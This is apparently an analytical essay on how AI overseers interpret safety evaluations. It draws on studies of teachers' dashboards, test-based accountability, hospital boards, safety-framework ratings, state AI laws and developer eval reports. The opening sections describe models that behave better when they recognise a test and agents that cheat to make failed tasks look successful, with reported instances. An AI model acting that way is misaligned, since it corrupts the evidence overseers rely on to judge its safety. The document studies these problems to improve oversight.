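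A safety evaluation with no red cells is a display with no flags. How reassuring it should be depends on how likely the tests were to catch a problem if there was one. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For a clean result, the likelihood ratio is:

(1 − h) / (1 − f)

Again, h is the chance of a flag when the model has a problem, and f is the chance of a false alarm when it has none. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious problem, and f is 5 per cent.

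| Chance that the tests catch a real problem | Suspicion after a flag | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 79% | 6% |
| 37.5% | 65% | 14% |

Halving the tests' power weakens a flag as evidence fairly little, so a flag is still a good reason to investigate. But it more than doubles the suspicion that remains after a clean result. If the tests' power fell to 5 per cent, the same as the rate of false alarms, a clean result would leave the suspicion unchanged at 20 per cent.

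Two kinds of model behaviour can reduce that power without changing anything on the display. One is test awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the evaluation measures how it behaves under observation, but the overseer needs to know how it behaves the rest of the time. A teacher has the same difficulty when a group goes back to work as the teacher walks over. OpenAI reported signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, but these do not prove that the model behaves worse in ordinary use, since a model can recognise a test and act no differently.

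The other is cheating, which can make a failed task look like a success, as copying did for the group on the progress chart. The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker include only cheating that testers detected, so they too depend on h. They come from tests designed to tempt agents to cheat, and do not show how often a model cheats in other safety evaluations. Still, an overseer who sees a good score from a model that often cheats has reason to ask whether anyone inspected the runs behind it.

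Adding tests helps less than it seems if they share a weakness. Three clean results from independent tests, each with a 75 per cent chance of catching the problem, would cut the overseer's suspicion from 20 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if the model recognised all three as tests and behaved well for that reason, the second and third results would add almost nothing to the first.

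## When a dashboard leads to box-ticking

An overseer who doubts a clean result still has to act on that doubt, for example by asking to read the runs behind the result. It is easier to note that every test has a score and move on. This is box-ticking, which means satisfying an indicator or procedure without judging what it stands for. Studies of schools give some idea of when people do this, starting with what teachers do after looking at a dashboard.

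### What teachers do after they look

In *How Teachers integrate Dashboards into their Feedback Practices*, Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar (2020) observed Dutch primary-school teachers whose pupils practised arithmetic and spelling on tablets. The software showed each answer on the teacher's screen as a green circle if it was right and a red one if it was wrong.

The two researchers had earlier observed 38 mathematics lessons with the same software. Teachers looked at the dashboard an average of 8.3 times in a 50-minute lesson, with a range of 2 to 22. Of the 317 looks, 118 led to feedback, 90 to extra instruction, and only 27 to a change in a pupil's materials or pace. The other 82 led to no visible action.

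Those 82 looks may still have been useful. In interviews after the lessons, teachers often said they had confirmed that the class was on track or had seen mistakes that could wait.

The dashboard also seems to have changed which pupils teachers helped. On their own initiative, teachers mostly helped the weakest pupils. After looking at the dashboard, they helped average and strong pupils more often, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The researchers see this as support for pupils who would normally have received less. But the weakest pupils may have received less help as a result, and the study did not measure what pupils learned.

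The 2020 study covered 65 lessons by 45 teachers and about 3,300 pieces of feedback, 18 per cent of which teachers gave after looking at the dashboard. In 15 lessons, they gave this feedback in blocks, separately from the rest of the teaching. In 37, they mixed it with answers to questions and spontaneous remarks. The other 13 lessons had no such feedback.

| Feedback after a look at the dashboard | Lessons with blocks | Mixed lessons |
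|---|---|---|
| Task (whether an answer is right) | 22% | 41% |
| Process (how the pupil goes about the work) | 25% | 29% |
| Personal ("You are doing fine") | 36% | 26% |
| Metacognitive (how pupils plan and check their work) | 17% | 4% |
| Social (how pupils work together) | 0% | 1% |

Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar suggest that teachers who mix have made the dashboard part of their routine and so give more effective feedback. The table supports only part of this. Personal remarks, which give a child little useful information, were more common in the blocks. But process and metacognitive feedback, which the researchers rank as the most effective kinds, together made up 42 per cent of the feedback in the blocks and 32 per cent in the mixed lessons. Nobody assigned teachers to either pattern, so the study can't show that mixing improved anything.

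A teacher who checks the screen, makes some encouraging remarks and returns to the lesson comes fairly close to box-ticking. A release committee might do something similar if it reviewed the safety scores as a separate agenda item and then discussed the launch without mentioning them.

### Whether dashboards help students

*Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 38 studies of dashboards' effects on students. In 78.9 per cent of the studies, only students saw the dashboard, and in about a tenth, both students and teachers did. The review left out effects on teaching, so it offers little evidence about teachers' dashboards.

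The reviewers converted results to a common scale, Cohen's d:

d = (average with the dashboard − average without it) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Of 34 results on achievement, 14 were negligible, 12 small, 3 medium and 5 large. Most of the larger effects have explanations other than the dashboard. Some studies compared students who used the dashboard with students who chose not to and were probably less diligent anyway. In another study, the comparison group worked with pen and paper, so the difference includes the effect of the software. In one study with a medium effect, the dashboard alerted a teacher who then helped the students, and Kaliisa and colleagues attribute most of that effect to the teacher.

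In one study of 813 students, teachers used a dashboard to run group activities. Participation rose by about half a standard deviation, but students' ratings of their own learning rose by only 0.10. Participation is valuable, but it is easier to raise than learning, and a school that judged the dashboard by participation would have considered it a clear success.

### When the score has consequences

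Few of these teachers had much to lose if a circle stayed red, but American schools under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 faced sanctions if too few pupils reached a "proficient" score on state tests. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) list unintended results of such policies, including inflated scores, a narrowed curriculum, cheating and "triage", which means concentrating on the pupils whose results will most affect the school's rating.

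To see why a school might do this, suppose the pass mark is 60, a child's score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 5 points, and extra lessons raise the expected score by 3 points.

| Child's expected score | Chance of passing without extra lessons | With extra lessons | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 points |
| 57 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| 75 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.1 points |

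Each child's expected score improves by the same amount, so a school judged by its average score would gain equally from helping any of them. But a school judged by its pass rate gains over thirty times as much from helping the child at 57 as from helping the child at 45. Staff who read the data correctly may therefore neglect the weakest child if they care about the rating.

*Below the bubble* (2005), by Jennifer Booher-Jennings, describes how teachers at an urban primary school in Texas diverted resources to "bubble kids", who were close to passing, and to pupils whose scores counted towards the school's rating. They also tried to remove pupils who might lower the rating, by referring them for special education. Booher-Jennings argues that the district and its surroundings had come to equate good teaching with high scores, which changed how teachers saw themselves and each other.

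Springer's *Accountability Incentives*, in Education Next, quotes another account by Booher-Jennings, in which a consultant tells teachers to colour their pupils green, yellow or red. Green was for children who would certainly pass, and red was for "hopeless cases" and children who did not count. The consultant wanted teachers to concentrate on the yellow children, who would give "the biggest return on your investment". At Greenbrook, which used the same three colours, the red children got the attention because red brought extra lessons. Which pupils get attention can therefore depend more on the consequence attached to a colour than on the colour itself.

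Larger studies give mixed results. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that after Chicago's 1996 and 2002 reforms, reading and maths scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the least advantaged. Their 2007 working paper of the same name suggests that the level of the pass mark determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities.

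Springer looked for the same pattern among 300,000 pupils in a western state and did not find it. In schools that had missed their targets, the lowest-scoring pupils gained about 0.20 standard deviations in maths, roughly twice as much as pupils just below the pass mark, and the strongest pupils did not lose ground. The state was mostly white and rural, and Springer used changes in test scores to infer where schools had put their effort. Still, the finding shows that a threshold with sanctions does not always lead to triage.

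In *Measure for Measure* (2014), Jennings and Sohn used data from a large urban district to try to reconcile such results. They found that educators under pressure focused on the pupils closest to the standard, so an easy standard helped weaker pupils and a hard one helped stronger pupils. That may explain part of Springer's result, since as many as 90 per cent of pupils in one grade met the standard in that study. It can't explain why the weakest pupils gained more than those just below the standard.

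Jennings and Sohn also found that educators taught skills specific to the high-stakes test to pupils who were close to meeting the standard. The effects on inequality appeared in that test but not in other tests of similar skills that had no consequences for the school. Ho and Polikoff conclude from earlier work on this problem that evidence that a test is valid when little depends on it is not enough to justify using it for accountability. If this applies to AI, a benchmark that compares models fairly in a research paper may stop doing so once buyers or regulators act on the score.

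### Teachers who ask why

Pressure also affects what teachers talk about when they meet to discuss results. In 2015, Horn, Kane and Wilson distinguished groups of mathematics teachers who used data to manage pass rates from groups who used it to improve their teaching. *Getting to the Why and How*, an ASCD article for teachers by Horn's team, divides such discussions into four questions: what to reteach, to whom, why pupils went wrong and how to teach the material better. A group that answers only the first two can list every topic to reteach and every pupil who needs it without learning anything about the pupils' thinking or its own lessons.

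Even good conditions may not prevent box-ticking. In *Teachers interpreting data for instructional decisions*, Garner, Thorne and Horn (2017) analysed what they considered a "best case", a meeting where sixth-grade maths teachers had a full day and an expert leader, which most groups don't get. The teachers still reduced complex abilities to numbers, preferred remedial work to better teaching and trusted that the test was valid. The study covered only one group and didn't compare it with teachers who weren't subject to accountability policy, so it can't show how much of this the policy caused. Other groups often have less time, and *Data use for equity* describes action plans that become cursory because time runs out.

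Garner's doctoral thesis, *Data Use For Instructional Improvement*, compares a group that treated results as a measurement of learning with one that treated them as an indicator of it. If a child gets four out of ten fractions questions right, a teacher who treats the score as a measurement may conclude that the child knows 40 per cent of the topic and needs more practice. A teacher who treats it as an indicator would look at the six wrong answers, and might find the same misunderstanding in all of them. Garner concludes that a group that treats results as an indicator is better placed to improve its teaching.

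AI overseers can ask the same four questions, but they can answer only "what" and "to whom" from a table of scores, such as the one that showed GPT-5.6 Sol's drop on self-harm.

### Four features that invite box-ticking

The school studies suggest that four features of a reporting system make box-ticking more likely. The evidence is better for the first two.

- **One threshold with a consequence.** The Texas and Chicago studies and Jennings and Sohn all support this, and Springer's study is evidence against it.
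- **An indicator that is cheaper to move than the thing it measures.** Jennings and Sohn provide the best evidence, since the effects they found on one test did not carry over to others.
- **No place to record reasons.** This is mostly an argument. If the record has room only for a tick, a careful reviewer and a careless one leave identical records, so the careful one gets no credit for the extra work. Greenbrook's silent meetings fit the argument, but nobody has compared them with meetings that recorded teachers' reasons.
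- **Reports that only go upwards.** This is an argument too. People who never hear what became of a report have little reason to make it informative, though they still have a reason to make it complete. Ho and Polikoff observe that higher officials can use their authority to demand more of schools, while schools have weaker means of demanding help in return.

Ho and Polikoff add that a low score can't show whether the cause was too little effort by pupils or teachers, or too little support from the system. Each side can use the same number to ask more of the other. Similarly, an AI company may score poorly on safety because it neglected the problem or because the field doesn't yet know how to solve it.

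### Percentage ratings of written commitments

Ratings of companies' safety frameworks are a good test of the second feature. A safety framework is a policy describing how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated these frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. They derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. Four dimensions count equally towards the total.

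Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion.

| Dimension | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
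| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Stelling and colleagues take the gap as evidence that companies could do much better now. But a typical company could also raise its score from 18 to 51 per cent just by copying its competitors' wording, without running more tests or hiring more people. The rating would have served its purpose if the company then kept its new promises, but the score would be just as high if it broke them.

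The researchers acknowledge that they rate whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company can earn points for a threshold that is too high to catch anything dangerous. They also acknowledge that ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. The AI company xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

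Companies can also rank quite differently on written commitments than on other measures. Meta scored 21 per cent for its written commitments and Google DeepMind 20, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5 and 20 per cent respectively. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, whereas AI Lab Watch also counts work such as safety research. An overseer who saw only "21 per cent" could easily mistake it for a rating of Meta's safety.

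However, SaferAI publishes a score, its reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. A company that wants to improve can see what is missing, and a sceptical reader can check the judgment. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. These details can protect against box-ticking only if people read beyond the league table.

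### Reporting duties in state laws

Three American states have turned parts of this voluntary system into law. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

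New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, but lawmakers left out third-party audits and whistleblower protection, and reduced the fines originally proposed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

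California's law doesn't set a safety score that models must reach, so developers have no equivalent of the school pass mark. Instead, they define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their frameworks. This creates a different temptation, to move the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds in cyber evaluations. That sequence doesn't prove why xAI dropped the thresholds, but nobody could say that Grok 4 had exceeded one under the final version.

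California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. This makes empty promises more expensive, though the maximum fine is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this category. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. SaferAI scores "we will" higher than "we may consider", but a company worried about fines has a reason to write "we may consider" because it is much harder to violate.

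SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had found that some commitments became weaker over time without a clear explanation, and this rule would make such changes easier to question. The rules for release reports are less demanding. A developer must summarise its assessments and their results, but the law doesn't explicitly require it to explain why those results justified releasing the model. A developer could therefore file a complete report that leaves out the judgment an overseer most needs to examine.

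Under SB 53, developers publish some information and send the rest only to the state. They normally submit confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. The public records law does not cover these summaries or the incident reports. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Confidentiality is reasonable because a detailed account of a security failure could help an attacker. But a developer that reports an incident may learn little from the annual report about whether others have had the same problem.

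One part of the law does require feedback. Large developers must let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation. Employees who get these updates have more reason to write a useful report next time.

### What fixed requirements do well

The main argument for requirements like these is that they make omissions visible. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature says major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. When each company chooses what to report, outsiders can't easily tell whether a missing result was bad, unavailable or overlooked. A fixed list lets anyone see that a required item is missing, and the state's attorney general can go to court over the omission.

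A tick is also adequate when it records what matters. Whether a company reported an incident within 15 days is a yes-or-no question, and an official can judge it properly by checking the date. A regulator can use boxes for questions like this and still ask for evidence and argument on whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

Fixed rules can even prevent some of the tricks that a threshold encourages. The state that Springer studied had to test at least 95 per cent of pupils in each of ten subgroups, so a school could not raise its pass rate by keeping many weak pupils away on test day. Similarly, requiring developers to report every test in an agreed set would stop them from publishing only the tests that make them look good. This is an inference from schools, but it depends on little more than arithmetic.

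How demanding a requirement is also matters. In the 1970s, many American states began to require pupils to pass a minimum-competency test, often before they could graduate. Ho and Polikoff quote a later verdict that such a test "was legislated as a lion but implemented as a lamb", because pass marks were low and pupils could retake it many times. A legal duty to publish a framework could be similarly weak if almost any document counts as one.

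Independent audits can show whether companies do what their documents promise, which neither a published framework nor a percentage rating can establish. But audits can also become box-ticking, since, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company could earn credit for promising an outside audit and then choose auditors without enough expertise or independence. The first practical test will come in Illinois in 2028, and the value of the audits there will depend largely on whether auditors examine companies' decisions or only confirm that the required documents exist.

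## How lab staff, regulators and boards read safety summaries

There is little direct evidence about how people who oversee AI read test results. It consists mainly of four interview studies, with fewer than 70 participants in total, and one experiment on a related kind of document. None of the researchers watched a company, a regulator or a board decide whether a model could be released. The interviews record what people say they find difficult but don't measure how good their judgments are.

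### What readers could not tell from a score

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) conducted the interviews closest to this subject for *Evaluation Cards*, while designing a new way to report test results. The paper reports 10 interviews in its abstract but 12 in its methods section, and its table lists 12 participants. They included people who test models at government agencies, engineers at AI companies, a policy assistant in the European Union and the policy head of a nonprofit.

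The researchers asked what participants needed from a test result and which missing information stopped them from doing their work. Nearly all the technical participants and most of the policy ones worried that nobody could repeat a test from the published details. All the policy participants wanted to know who had reported a result, since a developer's figure for its own model deserves less trust than an independent one. Both groups had trouble comparing scores from different sources. Policy participants also lacked the background to relate a score to a decision and had little time to piece it together from technical documents.

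The interviewers recruited participants through their own networks and showed them a tool the interviewers had built, so the praise for it is weak evidence. The complaints are more credible because people elsewhere made similar ones. For *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), Samson, Gornishka and colleagues interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how the city chooses language models. Even technical staff did not know common benchmarks and struggled to judge the scores. They said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another would do the job equally well and suit the city's other values better.

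Amsterdam's staff could not relate the number to anything the model would do in their own work. Teachers seldom have this problem. A teacher who sees that a pair got four fractions questions wrong knows what a fractions question is, and may misjudge only why the pair got them wrong. In the position paper *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", a figure that rarely comes with an explanation of what it is a percentage of, or for whom.

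Readers in the same organisation may also want different things from a summary. Amsterdam's advisory board of internal experts rated inclusion and factual accuracy highest. In a survey, 429 users of the city's chatbot rated quality and accuracy far above the other criteria, and rated inclusion much lower than the board had. An average that suited one group would misrepresent the other's priorities.

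Some readers treat good and bad scores differently. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 Americans who used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to justify one. This is sensible because a clean result is usually weaker evidence than a flagged problem. However, the interviewees were describing their own behaviour, and Amsterdam's staff admitted being tempted to do the opposite.

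Knowing that something is wrong may not help much either. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on another 19 interviews, with people who build products on language models. It describes teams that collected plenty of test data but could not use it to make improvements. They could not tell whether a failure came from the model, from their instructions to it or from the system that fetched its documents. The interviewees were not overseers, but an overseer who asks a company to fix a bad score depends on someone being able to identify the cause.

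### What public results leave out

Reuel and colleagues also audited about 102,000 public results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting was missing. For most tests, they checked only whether the results reported the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum answer length.

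A score reported without all its settings can still be correct, but a second tester who gets a different score cannot tell whether the model or the settings caused the difference. The audit may overstate how often settings go unreported, because the researchers took results from leaderboards and a shared database, which may have omitted settings that companies published. Still, other documentation was also thin. The median benchmark had about 3 of the 28 items the researchers looked for.

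In 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so a reader rarely has a second measurement to compare with the first. That single source was usually independent of the developer. On safety benchmarks, the developer was the only source in 0.8 per cent of cases. This figure covers public benchmarks, which outsiders can run, but excludes companies' private tests, such as those behind OpenAI's self-harm scores.

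Where several parties had reported on the same model and benchmark, 7.2 per cent of the combinations showed a gap of more than 5 per cent of the scale. Where organisations had scored the same measure, 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9 per cent, showed a gap that large. Both figures are correct, but the second is about seven times the first, presumably because most of the combinations had no measure in common. A reader who wanted to know how often testers disagree could quote either figure.

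Some gaps between reported scores were large. One organisation reported that GPT-5 scored 84.7 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, while another reported 98.9. Llama 3.2 scored 20.9 and 61.8 per cent on a knowledge test, but it comes in several sizes, so the two testers may have used different ones. The audit's software can also create false disagreements by matching benchmark names incorrectly, or hide a second source by splitting one benchmark into two. In a sample of 200 names, it identified 77.4 per cent correctly.

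*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that such gaps are concentrated in the claims with the greatest consequences. If so, overseers will find the most important claims the hardest to check.

### A short card against a full report

The only experiment in this group tested a summary of an AI system's risks and benefits, not of its test scores. For *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues recruited 235 people online: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each participant read about two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. They read a short card about one system and a full report about the other.

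After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the company using the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read.

| Report → card | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
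| Quality of email (1–5) | 2.17 → 3.53 | 2.31 → 3.59 | 1.91 → 2.92 |
| Arguments per email | 2.61 → 3.53 | 2.95 → 3.26 | 1.57 → 2.34 |
| Time taken (min:sec) | 7:40 → 6:05 | 9:55 → 7:24 | 6:34 → 5:26 |
| Ease of use (0–100) | 59 → 67 | 58 → 69 | 49 → 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The card was clearly easier to use, and its readers wrote better emails in less time. But the researchers did not mark the decision itself, which had no correct answer, so the better emails don't show that the card led to better decisions. For full marks, an email had to be specific, make a clear recommendation and give varied arguments about such things as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. Those are also the card's main headings, so a participant who took one point from each part of the card would have done well. Emails in favour scored almost exactly the same on average as emails against.

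The card also showed, in colour, the system's risk level under the European Union's AI Act. Some participants may therefore have started with a conclusion and then looked for reasons to support it, as teachers could with an advising dashboard. One developer complained that the report "didn't advise in any direction".

Other participants thought the card too simple for a complex decision. One developer liked its brevity but wanted "a little more substance", and another suspected that something was missing from the big picture. Such suspicion is useful in an overseer, but in this experiment it could not have uncovered an omission, because the card and the report covered the same content. Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace detailed reports, particularly when a company has to prove that it complies with a rule. Their results support using a card to introduce a report, but do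 not show whether people who read only the card would notice a serious omission.

### How developers turn results into claims

AI companies usually publish their test results together with a conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew conclusions from their results. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, one of the company ratings mentioned earlier, objects mainly that the companies did not explain why their results indicated safety.

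The clearest example is OpenAI's o3 model, for which the company reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not crossed that threshold. Stein-Perlman thinks the results suggest that o3 did have dangerous abilities, and points out that OpenAI never said what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not say what they meant.

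Stein-Perlman also argues that testers often fail to bring out what a model can do. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a simple success rate, eight independent attempts would be enough to produce that jump:

1 − (1 − 0.15)⁸ = 0.73

When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman admits picking striking examples and could see only what the companies published, so the companies' private reasoning may have been better. One commenter defended the high thresholds, arguing that tests leave out the long memory and continual learning that real work requires. That argument is reasonable, but readers could assess it only if the companies had made it themselves.

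Reports from 2026 partly address these objections. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares several companies' documents. In the system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI rated persuasion as a "Medium" risk, although the voice results were low and the text results only "marginally" crossed the threshold. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported how often hidden malicious instructions succeeded with and without safeguards, so readers can separate the model's behaviour from the effect of the safeguards, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra card also states the thresholds for its biological and chemical tests.

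Anthropic's current policy also relies more on argument. According to Samadi, the company accepts that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Instead, it promises Risk Reports that should set out the threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk. OpenAI's framework likewise has its Safety Advisory Group weigh all the evidence rather than a single score. Readers get more reasoning but lose some of the protection of a fixed threshold, because a company that argues its case after seeing the results can choose an argument that fits them. Samadi is only one reader, and much of this analysis covers what the policies require, not how well particular reports meet those requirements.

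Board members may see the results later still. Stelling and colleagues quote the version of Anthropic's policy that they rated in 2025, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first decide to deploy a model. Before going ahead, they share that decision, the model's capability report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. The board can still object, but it reads the evidence after two senior people have committed to a conclusion.

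A thorough report does not prove that anyone understood it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that documents used to be better evidence of understanding, because people had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it. They say time pressure and AI-written text have weakened that link. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain the safety case, reason from it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They designed these tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.

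### Hospital boards and red flags

Hospital boards resemble AI companies' boards more closely than teachers do, because both kinds of board meet at intervals and rely on figures from the managers they oversee. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality* (Brown, 2019) examines eight Australian public hospitals in 2016 and 2017. Brown read a year of each hospital's board and committee papers, interviewed 39 people (15 of them board members), and observed one meeting of each board's quality committee.

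Five of the boards received a summary table, and all five tables used traffic-light colours to compare results with targets. Many interviewees worried about red and orange flags caused by unrealistic targets. One quality manager described senior staff and board members who saw red and thought "oh my god we're not doing well in this", when the change was not statistically significant.

Some arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Suppose a hospital averages 25 falls a month, nothing about its care changes, and the falls are independent of one another. If the target is 25, the light will turn red in about 45 per cent of months. An arrow that compares each month with the last will point up or down 94 per cent of the time. A control chart avoids most of these false alarms by marking the range that chance can explain, usually three standard deviations either side of the average:

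25 ± 3 × √25 = 10 to 40

The count would exceed 40 by chance alone in only about one month in 500. Three of the hospitals used such limits on some of their incident graphs.

At Greenbrook, the children marked red took up most of the meeting, but evidence from hospitals suggests that people may eventually stop noticing a colour that never changes. Some hospitals aimed for no harm at all, which kept certain lights red so often that board members could get used to them. One hospital dealt with this by counting only preventable falls. That made the target realistic, but someone then had to decide which falls were preventable, and a hospital under pressure has a reason to classify too few that way.

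The same thing could easily happen with AI scores. If a dashboard had put arrows beside GPT-5.6 Sol's four self-harm scores, a board would have seen three arrows pointing down and one pointing up. The arrows would not have shown that only one of the four changes was statistically significant.

A board's main dashboard could also omit safety data that the hospital reported elsewhere. Brown found the number of serious incidents on only three of the eight boards' main dashboards, but six hospitals reported it on either the main dashboard or the quality committee's dashboards. In five hospitals, between 45 and 94 per cent of the indicators came from agreements with the state government, and a quality director said these were not necessarily the ones that mattered to the hospital.

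Even when hospitals received the same long report on a state survey of patients' experiences, they passed different amounts of it to their boards. Five passed on the whole report, and four of them added a briefing on the problems and what staff had done about them. Two cut it down to one or more of the figures in their government agreements, and one passed on nothing from the survey.

Brown did not measure whether patients fared better where reporting was better. Earlier surveys that Brown reviews linked boards' use of quality dashboards to slightly better care, but well-run hospitals may be more likely both to use dashboards and to provide better care.

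### How far the findings about teachers carry over

The term "AI overseer" covers people in very different positions, and the table compares typical cases. A government institute with its own testers is closer to the middle column than to the last.

| | Teacher | Lab staff | Board member or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a surprising result | Walks over and looks | Reads the responses or runs more tests | Usually has to ask the developer |
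| Familiarity | Same pupils every day | Successive models, months apart | A few models a year |
| Finding out if a judgment was right | Often in the same lesson | From use after release | Late, if at all |
| Source of the figures | Classroom software | Colleagues | The developer |
| Time to decide | Seconds or minutes | Days or weeks | Often one meeting |

Teachers explain results with what they already believe. This finding should apply more strongly to AI overseers, because they have less chance to discover that a belief was wrong. An overseer who approves a model and hears of no disaster cannot tell whether the judgment was good or lucky. Poor feedback also makes wrong advice more dangerous, because a reader who has learned to trust a faulty test may never see a case that shows the test is faulty.

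The hospital study adds some support for two other inferences, from people whose work is much closer to an AI board's. The first rested on Greenbrook, a single school, but adults who govern large organisations also reacted to colours in ways the data did not justify. The second came from schools that concentrated on whatever earned them a rating, and the hospital dashboards were similarly built around government agreements.

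Teachers who saw alerts still examined most of the unflagged pairs, but they could open those pairs' work with one click. Lab staff who can open individual responses might do the same. The finding is less reassuring for a board member who has only a two-page summary and so can't use the time an alert saves to check the rest.

Statistical help could make overseers better than teachers at telling a real change from noise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that anyone who knows the failure rate, the number of prompts and the required standard of evidence can calculate whether a test supports a safety claim. If a model passes n independent prompts without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is:

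1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A test of 300 prompts with no failures rules out failure rates above about 1 per cent. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Testers can also run the same questions on the same model again, whereas a child would remember them from the first test. But the calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, and it helps overseers only if someone does it. Control charts were available to all eight hospitals, but only a minority used them.

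Advice helped teachers who had 50 seconds per classroom, but it is less clear how this finding applies to AI overseers. They have far longer in principle, and SecureBio had three weeks between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its release. But the policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed were short of time, and someone with an hour for a long system card may be as rushed as a teacher with 50 seconds for five pairs.

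The classroom experiments also cannot show how readers allow for a source that stands to gain from the results, because the teachers' figures came from software that only counted children's mistakes. An AI developer chooses the tests, writes the conclusion and profits from the release. Overseers might read the developer's figures more sceptically than teachers read theirs, or might rely on them anyway because they have no others.

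## Which displays support judgment

A better layout can make some misreadings less likely, but it can't give overseers an independent source of figures. Researchers have tested only a few designs on readers, and none on people deciding whether to release an AI model. AI researchers support most of the displays they recommend with argument alone.

### Designs tested on readers

Risk matrices often number their levels from 1 to 5, even when each step multiplies the risk. In the British government's National Risk Register, each level of likelihood is five times the one below. With labels from 1 to 5, a drop from level 5 to level 4 looks as big as a drop from level 2 to level 1. If the levels are labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead, a reader can see that the first drop removes 500 units and the second only 4.

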